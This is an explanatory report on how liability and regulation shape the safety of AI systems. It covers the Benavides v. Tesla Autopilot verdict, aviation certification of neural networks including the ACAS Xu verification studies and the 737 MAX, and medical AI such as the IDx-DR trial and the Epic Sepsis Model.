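The largest verdict against Tesla came from a crash with a different cause. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot on a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot limited its speed there to 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. As the car approached a T-junction, he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

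The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash and showed a visual alert, but the driver was looking at the floor. The car hit the Tahoe and pushed it into two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Like the Waymo car that drove into a flood, it had detected the danger but failed to avoid it. Tesla's cars still had radar in 2019, so the lawsuit that followed, *Benavides v. Tesla*, was not about the move to cameras.

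The plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate, argued that Tesla should not have let McGee use Autopilot on that road. Tesla told owners in its manual to use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them switch it on elsewhere. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board had advised Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The board investigates accidents but can't order recalls, and Tesla did not respond to its advice.

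They also argued that Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive. McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in the three months he had owned the car. He often got around a strikeout by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

Tesla blamed McGee, who admitted that he had been looking down and knew he was responsible for driving safely. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot had made him complacent, but their experts conceded that keeping Autopilot off that road would not have stopped him from speeding, and that he might have reached for his phone anyway. Judge Beth Bloom ruled in June 2025 that a crash can have more than one legal cause and sent the main claims to a jury.

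In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded compensation of $19.5 million to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The compensation covers only Tesla's share, so the jury valued the whole harm at about $129 million. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs had sued McGee separately and settled with him.

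Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026). If it had expected to pay $243 million after a loss, refusing would have made financial sense only if it put its chance of losing below about 25%. It may have expected to pay much less, since no jury had reached such a verdict against it before.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending. The Chamber and other business groups argue that the verdict would create a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. If the court agrees with them, a carmaker will have less reason to install a safeguard before its rivals do.

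### What an injured person has to prove

In Florida, the injured person must show that a design defect was more likely than not a substantial cause of the injury, so the maker wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. A design can be defective because it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or because a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Either way, the injured person needs expert witnesses. New European rules ease this burden in some cases.

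A case can end early if the plaintiff has no expert. In January 2026, a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim that a faulty Tesla touchscreen had caused a crash, because the driver offered only her own testimony (Insurance Journal, *Driver Fails to Back Up Claim That Tesla Touchscreen Defect Caused Accident*, 2026). Even good experts may not be able to tell what the software did. In *Benavides*, the plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings couldn't determine whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or they had failed independently.

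The plaintiffs got to trial anyway because they could point to design choices anyone can understand, such as letting drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not built for. Liability therefore gives a firm more reason to correct a design choice that is easy to explain to a jury, such as leaving out radar, than a fault hidden in a neural network.

It also mattered that the victims were third parties. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this was the first such case against Tesla with a third-party victim. The school's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* reports that in most states, a driver who sued after the same division of blame would have received nothing.

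This greatly reduces the share of harm that Tesla pays for. For example, ten crashes might each do $10 million of harm, with Tesla 33% to blame for each. If the victims are drivers in eight of the crashes and bystanders in two, the eight drivers recover nothing. Tesla pays $6.6 million of the $100 million if both bystanders prove their case, and $3.3 million if only one does.

Punitive damages can make up some of the difference. With them, Tesla owes 5.7 times its share of the harm from the crash, enough to cover that crash and almost five others like it whose victims recover nothing. But courts set punitive damages to punish bad conduct, not according to how many victims go uncompensated. Florida allows them only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, as the defence law firm WSHB explains.

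That standard is hard to meet. In February 2025, a Florida appeals court rejected a punitive claim over the 2019 death of Jeremy Banner, another Tesla driver. Kuntz (2025), the judge who wrote the opinion, found that Banner's estate had not shown the required level of negligence. Tesla (2025) relied on that ruling when it asked Bloom to remove the punitive award. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) adds that the jury that made the award held the driver in that case primarily responsible. If the award is not removed, Tesla argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, or that the Constitution limits them to an equal amount.

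### The verdict against the cost of prevention

The appeal could greatly change the size of the incentive. The table shows what Tesla would pay under each outcome if the compensation stays the same and, for scale, the amount per car across the 3.2 million cars in the visibility investigation.

| Outcome of the appeal | Tesla pays | Per car | Similar crashes covered, counting Tesla's share only |
|---|---|---|---|
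| Verdict stands | $242.6 million | $76 | 5.7 |
| Punitive damages capped at three times compensation | $170.4 million | $53 | 4 |
| Punitive damages equal to compensation | $85.2 million | $27 | 2 |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | $13 | 1 |

Tesla takes in close to $100 billion a year, so even the full verdict is about 0.24% of that, less than one day's sales. Fitting lidar to 3.2 million new cars at $140 each would cost about $450 million, not counting installation, computing or software. The sensors would have to prevent almost two such verdicts to pay for themselves. Adding them to cars already on the road would cost far more.

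The plaintiffs wanted Tesla to restrict where Autopilot works. That is a better comparison for this crash than lidar, because the car had already detected the Tahoe. The restriction requires little more than map data and software, so most of its cost would come from Autopilot working in fewer places and from annoyed customers. FSD costs $99 a month, or $1,188 a year. If similar restrictions led about 204,000 owners to cancel FSD for a year, Tesla would lose as much as it would by paying the verdict.

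However, one verdict is a poor measure of what Tesla expects to pay in future. Electrek, which is often critical of Tesla, puts the company's exposure to lawsuits at up to $14.5 billion. If Tesla expected to pay even a tenth of that, and lidar would prevent a third of those losses, the sensors would be worth buying. But suits over Tesla crashes often end in dismissal or settlement, and many of the claims may have nothing to do with sensors.

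### What Tesla changed, and when

Tesla's clearest safety changes came before the verdict and after contact with regulators. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, and Tesla responded in 2023 with a recall that added stricter controls. Cummings thought these controls would probably have prevented the Key Largo crash, because they would have suspended McGee from Autopilot. Tesla still did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, and NHTSA counted 20 crashes after the recall. The new visibility detector also dates from before the verdict. Tesla may have begun it because NHTSA now knew about the fatal crash, or because Tesla's own staff had only just learned of the crash.

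No published evidence links the verdict to a change in Tesla's sensors or in where owners can use FSD, and Tesla's marketing didn't become noticeably more cautious. In December 2025, four months after the verdict, a user asked whether he could text while using FSD, and Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". The next month, Tesla wrote that FSD could drive in whiteout conditions. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether these and 13 other public statements are accurate. In November 2026, Tesla released a version of FSD that adjusts its speed better in bad weather, according to 试驾备忘录, but this was during the investigation and more than a year after the verdict.

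Robotaxis give Tesla a stronger financial reason to change, since there is no driver to take most of the blame. If a robotaxi caused the same $129 million of harm and Tesla were fully responsible, it would owe three times as much compensation as it does in *Benavides*. On September 3, 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, Texas. It told NHTSA that it would expand gradually to more cars and places, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Tesla was therefore much more careful about the operating domain when it could no longer rely on a driver, though it still did not return to radar or add lidar.

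## Aircraft: proof of safety before use

An aircraft maker has to prove that its design is safe before the aircraft may carry passengers, whereas the people who sued Tesla after a fatal crash had to prove that the company's design was defective. Sovero's *Aircraft Certification* (2026) explains that makers of large aircraft in the United States must demonstrate compliance with federal airworthiness standards.

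The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, applies the same burden of proof to AI. Under the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the designer must show that a system performs its intended function and that the risk from any failure is acceptable. A maker that adds AI to an approved aircraft must get the aircraft recertified and provide new evidence for every later version of the AI. Waymo can update its whole fleet's driving software within a couple of weeks, which would be very hard under this rule.

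### One failure in a billion hours

How much proof a firm needs depends on how much harm a failure could do. Regulators sort failures into five classes, each with a matching level of rigour for software, from A to E. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) gives the approximate targets for hourly failure rates below.

| Failure class | Typical effect | Target: at most one in | Software level |
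|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft and many deaths | 1 billion hours | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10 million hours | B |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | 100,000 hours | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1,000 hours | D |
| No safety effect | None | No target | E |

The figure of a billion comes from a rough calculation in the official guidance. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this rate equally among them, which gives one in a billion hours for each.

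### Why testing cannot supply the proof

Suppose a system fails at a rate of *r* per hour. The chance that it gets through *n* hours of testing without a failure is about e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, a firm needs a test so long that a system with rate *r* would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. That happens when *rn* is about 3, so

*failure-free hours needed ≈ 3 ÷ target rate*

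To show by testing that catastrophic failures are rare enough, aircraft would have to fly 3 billion hours without one. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years. One failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and if engineers changed the system to correct it, they would have to start again.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research organisation, made the same calculation for driving in *Driving to Safety*. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a self-driving fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred test cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need more than 12 years to drive that far. Waymo's cars had driven about that distance without a driver by mid-2026, though with many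 versions of the software. At 30 mph, the human death rate is about one per 3 million hours. Aviation allows each kind of catastrophic failure only about a three-hundredth of that rate, so its target is much harder to demonstrate.

Even a 3-billion-hour test would prove little if inputs in service differed from those in the test or turned up at different rates. The formula assumes that both will stay about the same, and unusual inputs break that assumption. For example, a collision-avoidance system might always fail when the other aircraft is extremely fast. If such encounters happen once in 10 billion hours, the system has a 74% chance of passing the full test. If a new kind of fast aircraft then makes them happen once in 10,000 hours, the system will fail 100,000 times as often as the target allows.

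Aircraft makers therefore rely heavily on design. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, a firm can confirm that rate with 300,000 hours of testing. If two such sensors fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, which is better than the target. This reasoning doesn't apply to two copies of one neural network, because both would receive the same strange input and make the same mistake.

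Lohn also calculated how far image classifiers were from aviation's standards. A classifier that processes ten pictures a second would need to be right 99.999997% of the time to fail only once in 1,000 hours, the most lenient target in the table. The best classifiers in 2020 got more than a tenth of pictures wrong on a standard test. The comparison is rough, since one misread picture rarely endangers an aircraft. But their error rate was more than 3 million times too high, and cutting it to a hundredth would still have left it tens of thousands of times too high.

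### Code that engineers can trace

Makers of ordinary aircraft software don't have to prove by testing that it meets its target either. The main standard for this software, DO-178C, warns that nobody can quantify the chance of a software error as engineers do for hardware that wears out. Makers instead have to follow a process that makes it hard for errors to go unnoticed. A requirement might be that the aircraft warns the crew if it descends below 500 feet with its wheels up. Engineers break this down into more detailed requirements, write code for each and test it. Reviewers can then trace any line of code back to the requirement it serves, and spot code that serves no requirement and might do something nobody intended.

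A neural network doesn't fit this process. Its behaviour comes from thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts together. No single weight carries out a requirement, so a reviewer can't establish what a given weight is for. The FAA describes the links between requirements and implementation as broken. It adds that the usual analysis of how each part could fail is also difficult, because engineers may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance.

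One standard measure of testing also becomes almost meaningless. Engineers check how much of a program their tests have run, because a branch that no test reached may contain a fault. But every input runs through nearly all of a neural network, so a single test can score 100%, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace.

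### What European regulators propose

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to replace this tracing with evidence about the training data and the finished network. An applicant would begin by declaring the operating domain. For a camera system that finds runways, this might be daylight approaches to paved runways with at least five kilometres of visibility. The applicant would then have to show that the system works safely throughout that domain, including in abnormal conditions and edge cases (EASA, 2026).

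Much of the evidence would concern the data. The runway system's developers would have to explain how they chose and labelled their pictures and show that they represented the whole domain, including wet runways and low sun. They would test the network on separate data and check that small disturbances did not change its output much. EASA's guidance also calls for numerical limits on how much worse a network may do on new inputs than on its training data. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that this usually takes a mix of varied tests and mathematical analysis.

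The remaining element is monitoring. During a flight, software would check whether the inputs were still within the domain and alert the crew if they were not. Over the longer term, the firm would look for declining performance and changes in the data.

A declared domain makes safety easier to prove, because the firm only has to show that its system works within that domain. But a runway with an unfamiliar pattern of paint could meet every declared condition and still cause the network to make a mistake. Monitoring for unusual inputs also has limits. Lohn notes that it helps most when the system has a safe fallback, and becomes less valuable as people hand over more of the work. A robotaxi can pull over, but an aircraft in flight needs a pilot or a second system that can take control immediately, and EASA warns that simply putting a person "in the loop" is not enough.

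These rules were not yet in force in late 2026. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, and public comments closed in March 2026. In September the agency had not yet published its responses (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026). Nor had it published a second proposal, planned for 2026, which will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation (Bailey, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, 2025). EASA's draft guidance of June 2026 already covers systems that work with no person present.

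### An unfinished standard and a modest first project

Regulators hope to rely partly on an industry standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee writing it, run jointly by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, has existed since 2019. A first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, according to its presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). By early December 2026, the standard was still a draft, with a new publication target of December 31 (EUROCAE's *WG-114*).

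The first edition will cover only networks that learned from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It will also go no higher than level C, so a firm can't use it for a network whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. EASA has set much the same limits for the first applications it will accept. Seven years of work have therefore produced no agreed way to prove that a network is safe enough for the most critical jobs.

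The two regulators also disagree about what to examine. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft puts too much weight on how firms develop a network and too little on how the finished network performs. The FAA wants measurements of the network itself, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. A careful process makes mistakes less likely, but a firm could follow one and still produce a network that fails on some unusual input.

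For now, the FAA settles such questions one project at a time, in documents called issue papers. Collins Aerospace used one for a small network that suggests a good cruising altitude to the pilot. The network replaces a conventional program that needed much more computing. Collins gave the FAA a description of the conditions in which the network would work, the training data and the test results, and they agreed on what would count as proof. Collins chose a function at level D, where a bad suggestion wastes little more than fuel because the pilot can ignore it.

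A firm can therefore satisfy a strict burden of proof without making its network more robust, by giving the network a less critical job. The FAA encourages this as a way to gain experience. But the target for level D is a million times more lenient than the one for level A, so a network could meet it comfortably for decades without anyone learning whether it was fit for more critical work. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on research from 2021 to 2024, recommends new standards and certification processes for AI.

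### ACAS Xu: a table that became a network

One of the most closely examined neural networks was meant for ACAS Xu, a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. ACAS Xu advises the drone to turn left or right, either weakly or strongly, or to do nothing. It bases this advice on the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles, both speeds, the time until the two are at the same height, and its own previous advice.

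The original system uses a lookup table and contains no neural network. Its designers divided each of those seven quantities into steps, which gave 120 million combinations, and a computer calculated a score for each piece of advice in each combination. The table holds 600 million of these scores. In flight, the system finds the combination nearest to the current measurements and gives the advice with the best score.

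The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is too much for certified aircraft computers. Certifying new hardware is slow and expensive, so Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a network that was meant to run on existing hardware and reproduce the table's scores. This reduced the storage to 2.4 megabytes. Engineers thus had a reason to use a network, even though its safety is much harder to prove.

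A network that copies the scores closely can still give the wrong advice. If the table scores a left turn at 10.1 and a right turn at 10.0, an error of 0.2 can reverse their order. Julian and colleagues therefore trained the network with a heavier penalty for errors that could change which advice scored best. With an ordinary penalty, the network reproduced the table's advice to turn 72–74% of the time, and with the new one 90–94%. In millions of simulated encounters, the usual test of average performance, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, perhaps because it smoothed over the jumps between entries.

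### What researchers proved about it

*Reluplex (2017)* describes an attempt to use formal verification to rule out dangerous mistakes in rare situations. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property for every possible input. By 2017, the designers had replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones, each for a different combination of previous advice and time until the aircraft reached the same height.

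Each of the 45 networks has 300 units. A unit passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise gives zero. Once we know which units give zero, the rest of the network is simple arithmetic, and a computer can quickly check whether any input breaks the property. But 300 units with two states each allow up to 2^300 combinations, a 91-digit number. Reluplex, the program the work is named after, avoids trying them all. It starts with a solution that may break the rules for some units, repairs those units one by one, and splits the problem into two cases only when repairs to a unit keep failing. It can find an input that breaks the property, which engineers can then study, or prove that none exists by ruling out every case.

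The researchers checked ten properties. The table gives six of them, and Reluplex also proved another three, each for one network.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| The system never advises doing nothing when an intruder is directly ahead (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| It advises a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left | Proved for the one network tested |
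| "Do nothing" keeps a good score when the intruder is distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks, unresolved for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "do nothing" never has the worst score | Failed for 35 of 36 networks |
| After a weak left turn, with a large gap in height, the advice is to continue or do nothing | Failed for the one network tested |

Reluplex could not settle the remaining property, that the system never advises a strong turn when the gap in height is large, for the one network tested. The researchers later judged the 35 failures acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. Checking the score for a distant intruder took more than four and a half days of computing. Reluplex also rounded its numbers to save time, so a rounding error could in principle have invalidated a proof.

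A more important limit was that each property concerned a single piece of advice, but ACAS Xu gives new advice every second while both aircraft move. A sequence of advice can end in a collision even if each piece looks reasonable by itself.

### Collisions that the proofs had not covered

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whole encounters between a drone and an intruding aircraft. They made the task as easy as they could for the networks by assuming that the sensors were perfect, the drone followed advice instantly, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. A system that could not prevent a collision under these conditions would be unlikely to do better in real air traffic.

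They worked backwards from every way in which the two aircraft could come within 500 feet of each other at the same height. They calculated where both aircraft must have been a second earlier, and which of those positions would have led the networks to give the necessary advice. They repeated this until they either ran out of possible positions or reached the start of an encounter. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, angles and speeds before feeding them to the networks. When they found a collision, they replayed it without the rounding.

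It usually took less than a minute to find a failure. In some cases, a slow drone could not avoid a fast intruder because the system did not react until the two were about ten nautical miles apart. In a more worrying case, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger. In a third, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the collision. The cause was probably the way the system represents angles. Directly behind the drone, the angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, so a tiny movement of the intruder causes an enormous change in the network's input.

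Bak and Tran did prove that the version with rounded inputs never collided in a much narrower operating domain, with the drone flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. But 1,000 feet per second is about 680 mph, faster than an airliner cruises. The designers had trained the networks for speeds down to 100 feet per second, where most drones fly and the collisions occurred.

Bak and Tran also tried to find the collisions by random simulation. When the aircraft started at different heights, a batch of 1.5 million encounters contained an average of 0.07 collisions, so such a batch has a 93% chance of containing none. Developers had used the same number of encounters in earlier tests of the system, though they drew them from models of real traffic. Using the formula for failure-free tests, engineers could conclude from a collision-free batch that fewer than one random encounter in 500,000 ends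 in a collision. They would be right, but they would have no hint that the system can steer a drone into another aircraft.

Bak and Tran tested only the networks, so the original table may share some of these faults. For example, the limited range at which the system reacts is probably part of the design that the networks copied. One proposed remedy, in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), builds on a hybrid system that divides all situations into boxes. A verification program checks whether the network can ever give different advice from the table in each box, and the system can keep the relevant part of the table for the boxes where the advice might differ. In an earlier version, what remained of the table took up less memory than the network, so most of the table's 2 gigabytes could be deleted. But the program doesn't check whether the advice prevents collisions, so the hybrid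 is only as safe as the table.

Another remedy is to compress the table exactly instead of replacing it with a network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), by researchers in Toulouse, describes a way to do this with a large diagram of yes-or-no questions. The diagram always gives the same advice as the original table, and engineers can check its properties directly. ACAS Xu still uses certified tables. For a firm that must prove safety in advance, an exact method that fits on the aircraft is more attractive than a network with better average results.

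### What strict rules cost

Delaying a network's release until its maker has proved it safe can lead to deaths that the network would have prevented. Suppose a system that warns helicopter pilots of power lines would prevent five fatal crashes a year but cause one. Spending three years removing the fault before release would lead to 12 more fatal crashes in that time than releasing the system at once. The corrected system would prevent one more crash a year than the faulty one, so it would take 12 years of use to make up for the delay. A regulator may still insist on waiting, partly because people will blame it for a crash that an approved system causes but seldom for one that an unapproved system would have prevented.

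But nobody knows these numbers beforehand. A firm may sincerely believe that its system prevents five crashes and causes one when it actually prevents one and causes five, and the proof is meant to catch that mistake. The example is a better argument for quicker ways to gather evidence than for dropping the requirement.

Some of the delay comes from uncertainty about what regulators will accept, which the FAA calls a barrier to adoption. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if Europe and the United States keep separate processes, the cost of proving safety twice will probably keep learned components out of aircraft. Their employers would benefit from easier approval, but the warning is plausible for small products. If proving the altitude network safe cost more than the fuel it saved, no firm would pursue it. In the summer of 2026, Congress was considering a bipartisan bill to speed up approval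 of new aircraft such as electric air taxis. The bill would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving its issue papers, according to Inman, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification*.

### The 737 MAX

Strict rules can also fail to keep a dangerous aircraft on the ground. Boeing's 737 MAX had a flight-control program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. MCAS had no learned component. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single false reading could set it off. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, false readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

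MCAS did what its requirements specified, but the requirements made no adequate provision for a faulty sensor, so tracing the code would not have revealed the danger. Boeing relied on pilots as the fallback, as Tesla relies on drivers. It had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would trigger, so the tests were easier than the conditions pilots would face.

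The classification also affected how much work Boeing had to do. A failure in a lower class requires less evidence and allows a simpler design, so firms have a financial reason to rate failures as less severe. The FAA is supposed to correct for this, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS, and it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. As with Cruise, the regulator could judge only the evidence the company showed it.

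American airlines could not fly the 737 MAX for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off if they disagreed, a simple software change it could have made before the first crash. Congress tightened the certification rules in 2020. In 2024 the FAA standardised how makers assess the safety of systems, including flight controls, and applicants now have ways to mark information as safety-critical (FAA's *N 8110.120*). The agency has since held back the 737 MAX 10, another version of the aircraft, over a software problem, while the US transport secretary, Sean Duffy, has been pressing for faster approvals, according to *USA wollen neue Verkehrsflugzeuge schneller zertifizieren*.

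## Medical AI: an eye-screening device tested before sale and a sepsis alarm tested after

Medical regulators accept much weaker proof than aviation regulators do, and for some software they ask for none. In the United States, a firm needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, to sell a program that reads photographs of the eye. It may not need permission to sell one that searches hospital records for signs of a deadly illness. One product of each kind came out in 2018. The eye-screening device IDx-DR first had to pass a trial in ordinary clinics. The Epic Sepsis Model spread to hundreds of hospitals, and outside researchers did not publish a large test of it until 2021, when they found that it worked badly.

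### A trial with beginners behind the camera

IDx-DR detects diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that causes more than 24,000 Americans a year to lose vision. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend, so the maker, IDx, designed the device for family doctors' clinics. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and the software decides whether the patient should see a specialist. No doctor has to look at the photographs, so nobody is likely to notice a mistake.

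For this device, the unusual inputs are mostly bad photographs. An inexperienced operator may take a picture that is out of focus or misses the right part of the retina, and a cataract can cloud the view. A trial with professional photographers would have provided little evidence about how the device would work in a clinic without them.

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and had the sites' own staff photograph their eyes. These staff had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. A certified photographer then took better pictures of the same patients with a different camera, and expert readers graded these to establish who had the eye disease.

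The researchers could fully analyse 819 patients. IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.2% after statistical adjustment. Its specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly cleared, was 90.7%. The company had discussed its targets with the FDA: 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The software could grade the images of 96.1% of patients.

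An almost identical version had detected 97% of cases in the laboratory, so the device missed about four times as large a share in the clinics. Bad photographs explain only part of the difference. The experts in the trial had wider, three-dimensional pictures and could find signs of disease that did not appear in the software's images. Still, a buyer who had seen only the laboratory result would have expected far fewer missed cases.

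IDx, which Abràmoff had founded, paid for the trial. To guard against bias, an outside firm locked the software before the trial and kept IDx from accessing it until the end. With only 198 cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 82%. The trial also left out people who already had symptoms such as blurred vision.

### What the FDA required

The FDA authorised IDx-DR on April 11, 2018, three months after IDx applied. It was the first medical AI system that the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the result. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, which reproduces the agency's decision summary, clinics may use the device only for adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy, and only with the Topcon NW400 camera.

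The authorisation also created a rule for later devices of the same kind. Under the eCFR, the online version of US federal regulations, a maker must test its device in the conditions where people will use it, measure how much the results vary with the operator and the camera, and show that its training programme works. For IDx-DR, the company had several operators photograph the same 24 patients with several cameras, and the software gave the same answer 99.6% of the time. But the cameras were all of the approved model, so the test gave no evidence about other models.

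The maker also needs a protocol for deciding which changes to the device are large enough to affect its safety. For IDx-DR, such a change requires a new submission to the FDA before release. The FDA took 269 days to review the submission for version 2.3, which it cleared in June 2022. When the company, by then called Digital Diagnostics, wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera, it ran a new study at eight clinics from March to November 2023, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. The handheld camera takes one picture of each eye instead of two, with less contrast, and covers less of the retina. Those differences could easily cause errors in software trained on the old pictures.

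*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of a competing device, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients in all. A firm might have run some of these trials without the rule, since doctors want evidence too. But under the rule, a firm gains no advantage over its rivals by skipping trials, because it then can't sell its device.

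### What rejected photographs cost patients and staff

Before IDx-DR looks for disease, a separate program checks the focus, colour, exposure and position of each photograph. If the photographs fail, the operator tries again, up to three times. If they still fail, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops, which can take half an hour, and gets three more attempts.

In the trial, only 65% of patients had usable pictures on the first attempt. Retries and eye drops raised the share to 96%, so about a third of the patients with usable pictures needed extra work by the staff. Of the 33 patients who still had no result, ten had the disease. A clinic that treated "no result" as a negative result would have missed all ten, so the FDA's conditions require the clinic to retest such patients immediately or refer them to a specialist.

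Google met the same problem on a larger scale in Thailand. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used Google's software to screen for the same disease. Nurses had previously photographed patients' eyes, made a first assessment and sent the pictures to an eye specialist. The software was meant to give patients an answer on the spot, but it rejected about a fifth of the images. Many of the clinics could not darken the room, so patients' pupils stayed small and the pictures came out dim.

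It made sense for the software to reject dim pictures, because a wrong guess could leave someone to go blind. But at first, a patient without a usable picture had to see a specialist, often at a distant hospital, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Suppose a clinic screens 100 people, ten of whom have the disease, and the software can't grade the pictures of 20. If the disease is equally common among those 20, the clinic sends 18 healthy people to hospital to find two who are ill.

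In the earlier example of misread forms, the firm paid for its own fallback. Here, when an image is rejected, patients lose a day's wages and pay a bus fare, and nurses spend time retaking photographs. A firm that worries about wrong diagnoses but bears none of these burdens will tend to reject too many images. Google responded to the complaints by changing the study's procedure so that specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel, according to its *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

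A larger Thai study covered 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. According to *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, the software was 94.7% accurate at identifying sight-threatening disease. Specialists still checked every image as a precaution. Clinics referred 31.5% of patients for disease, poor eyesight or images the software could not grade.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

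Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. About a third of the patients who die in US hospitals have it, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems sells record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, and in 2018 it released a model to warn of sepsis. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes from the patient's record and alerted staff if the score was high.

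Epic tested the model before release using records from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of only 0.63. The model missed sepsis in 1,709 of the 2,552 stays where it occurred (67%), yet it raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total.

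Only 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis, so staff had to examine about eight patients to find one case. Doctors were already treating most of the sepsis patients who triggered alerts. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 alerts, and these were the patients whom an alert might have helped. Nurses and doctors who get that many needless warnings may start to ignore them all.

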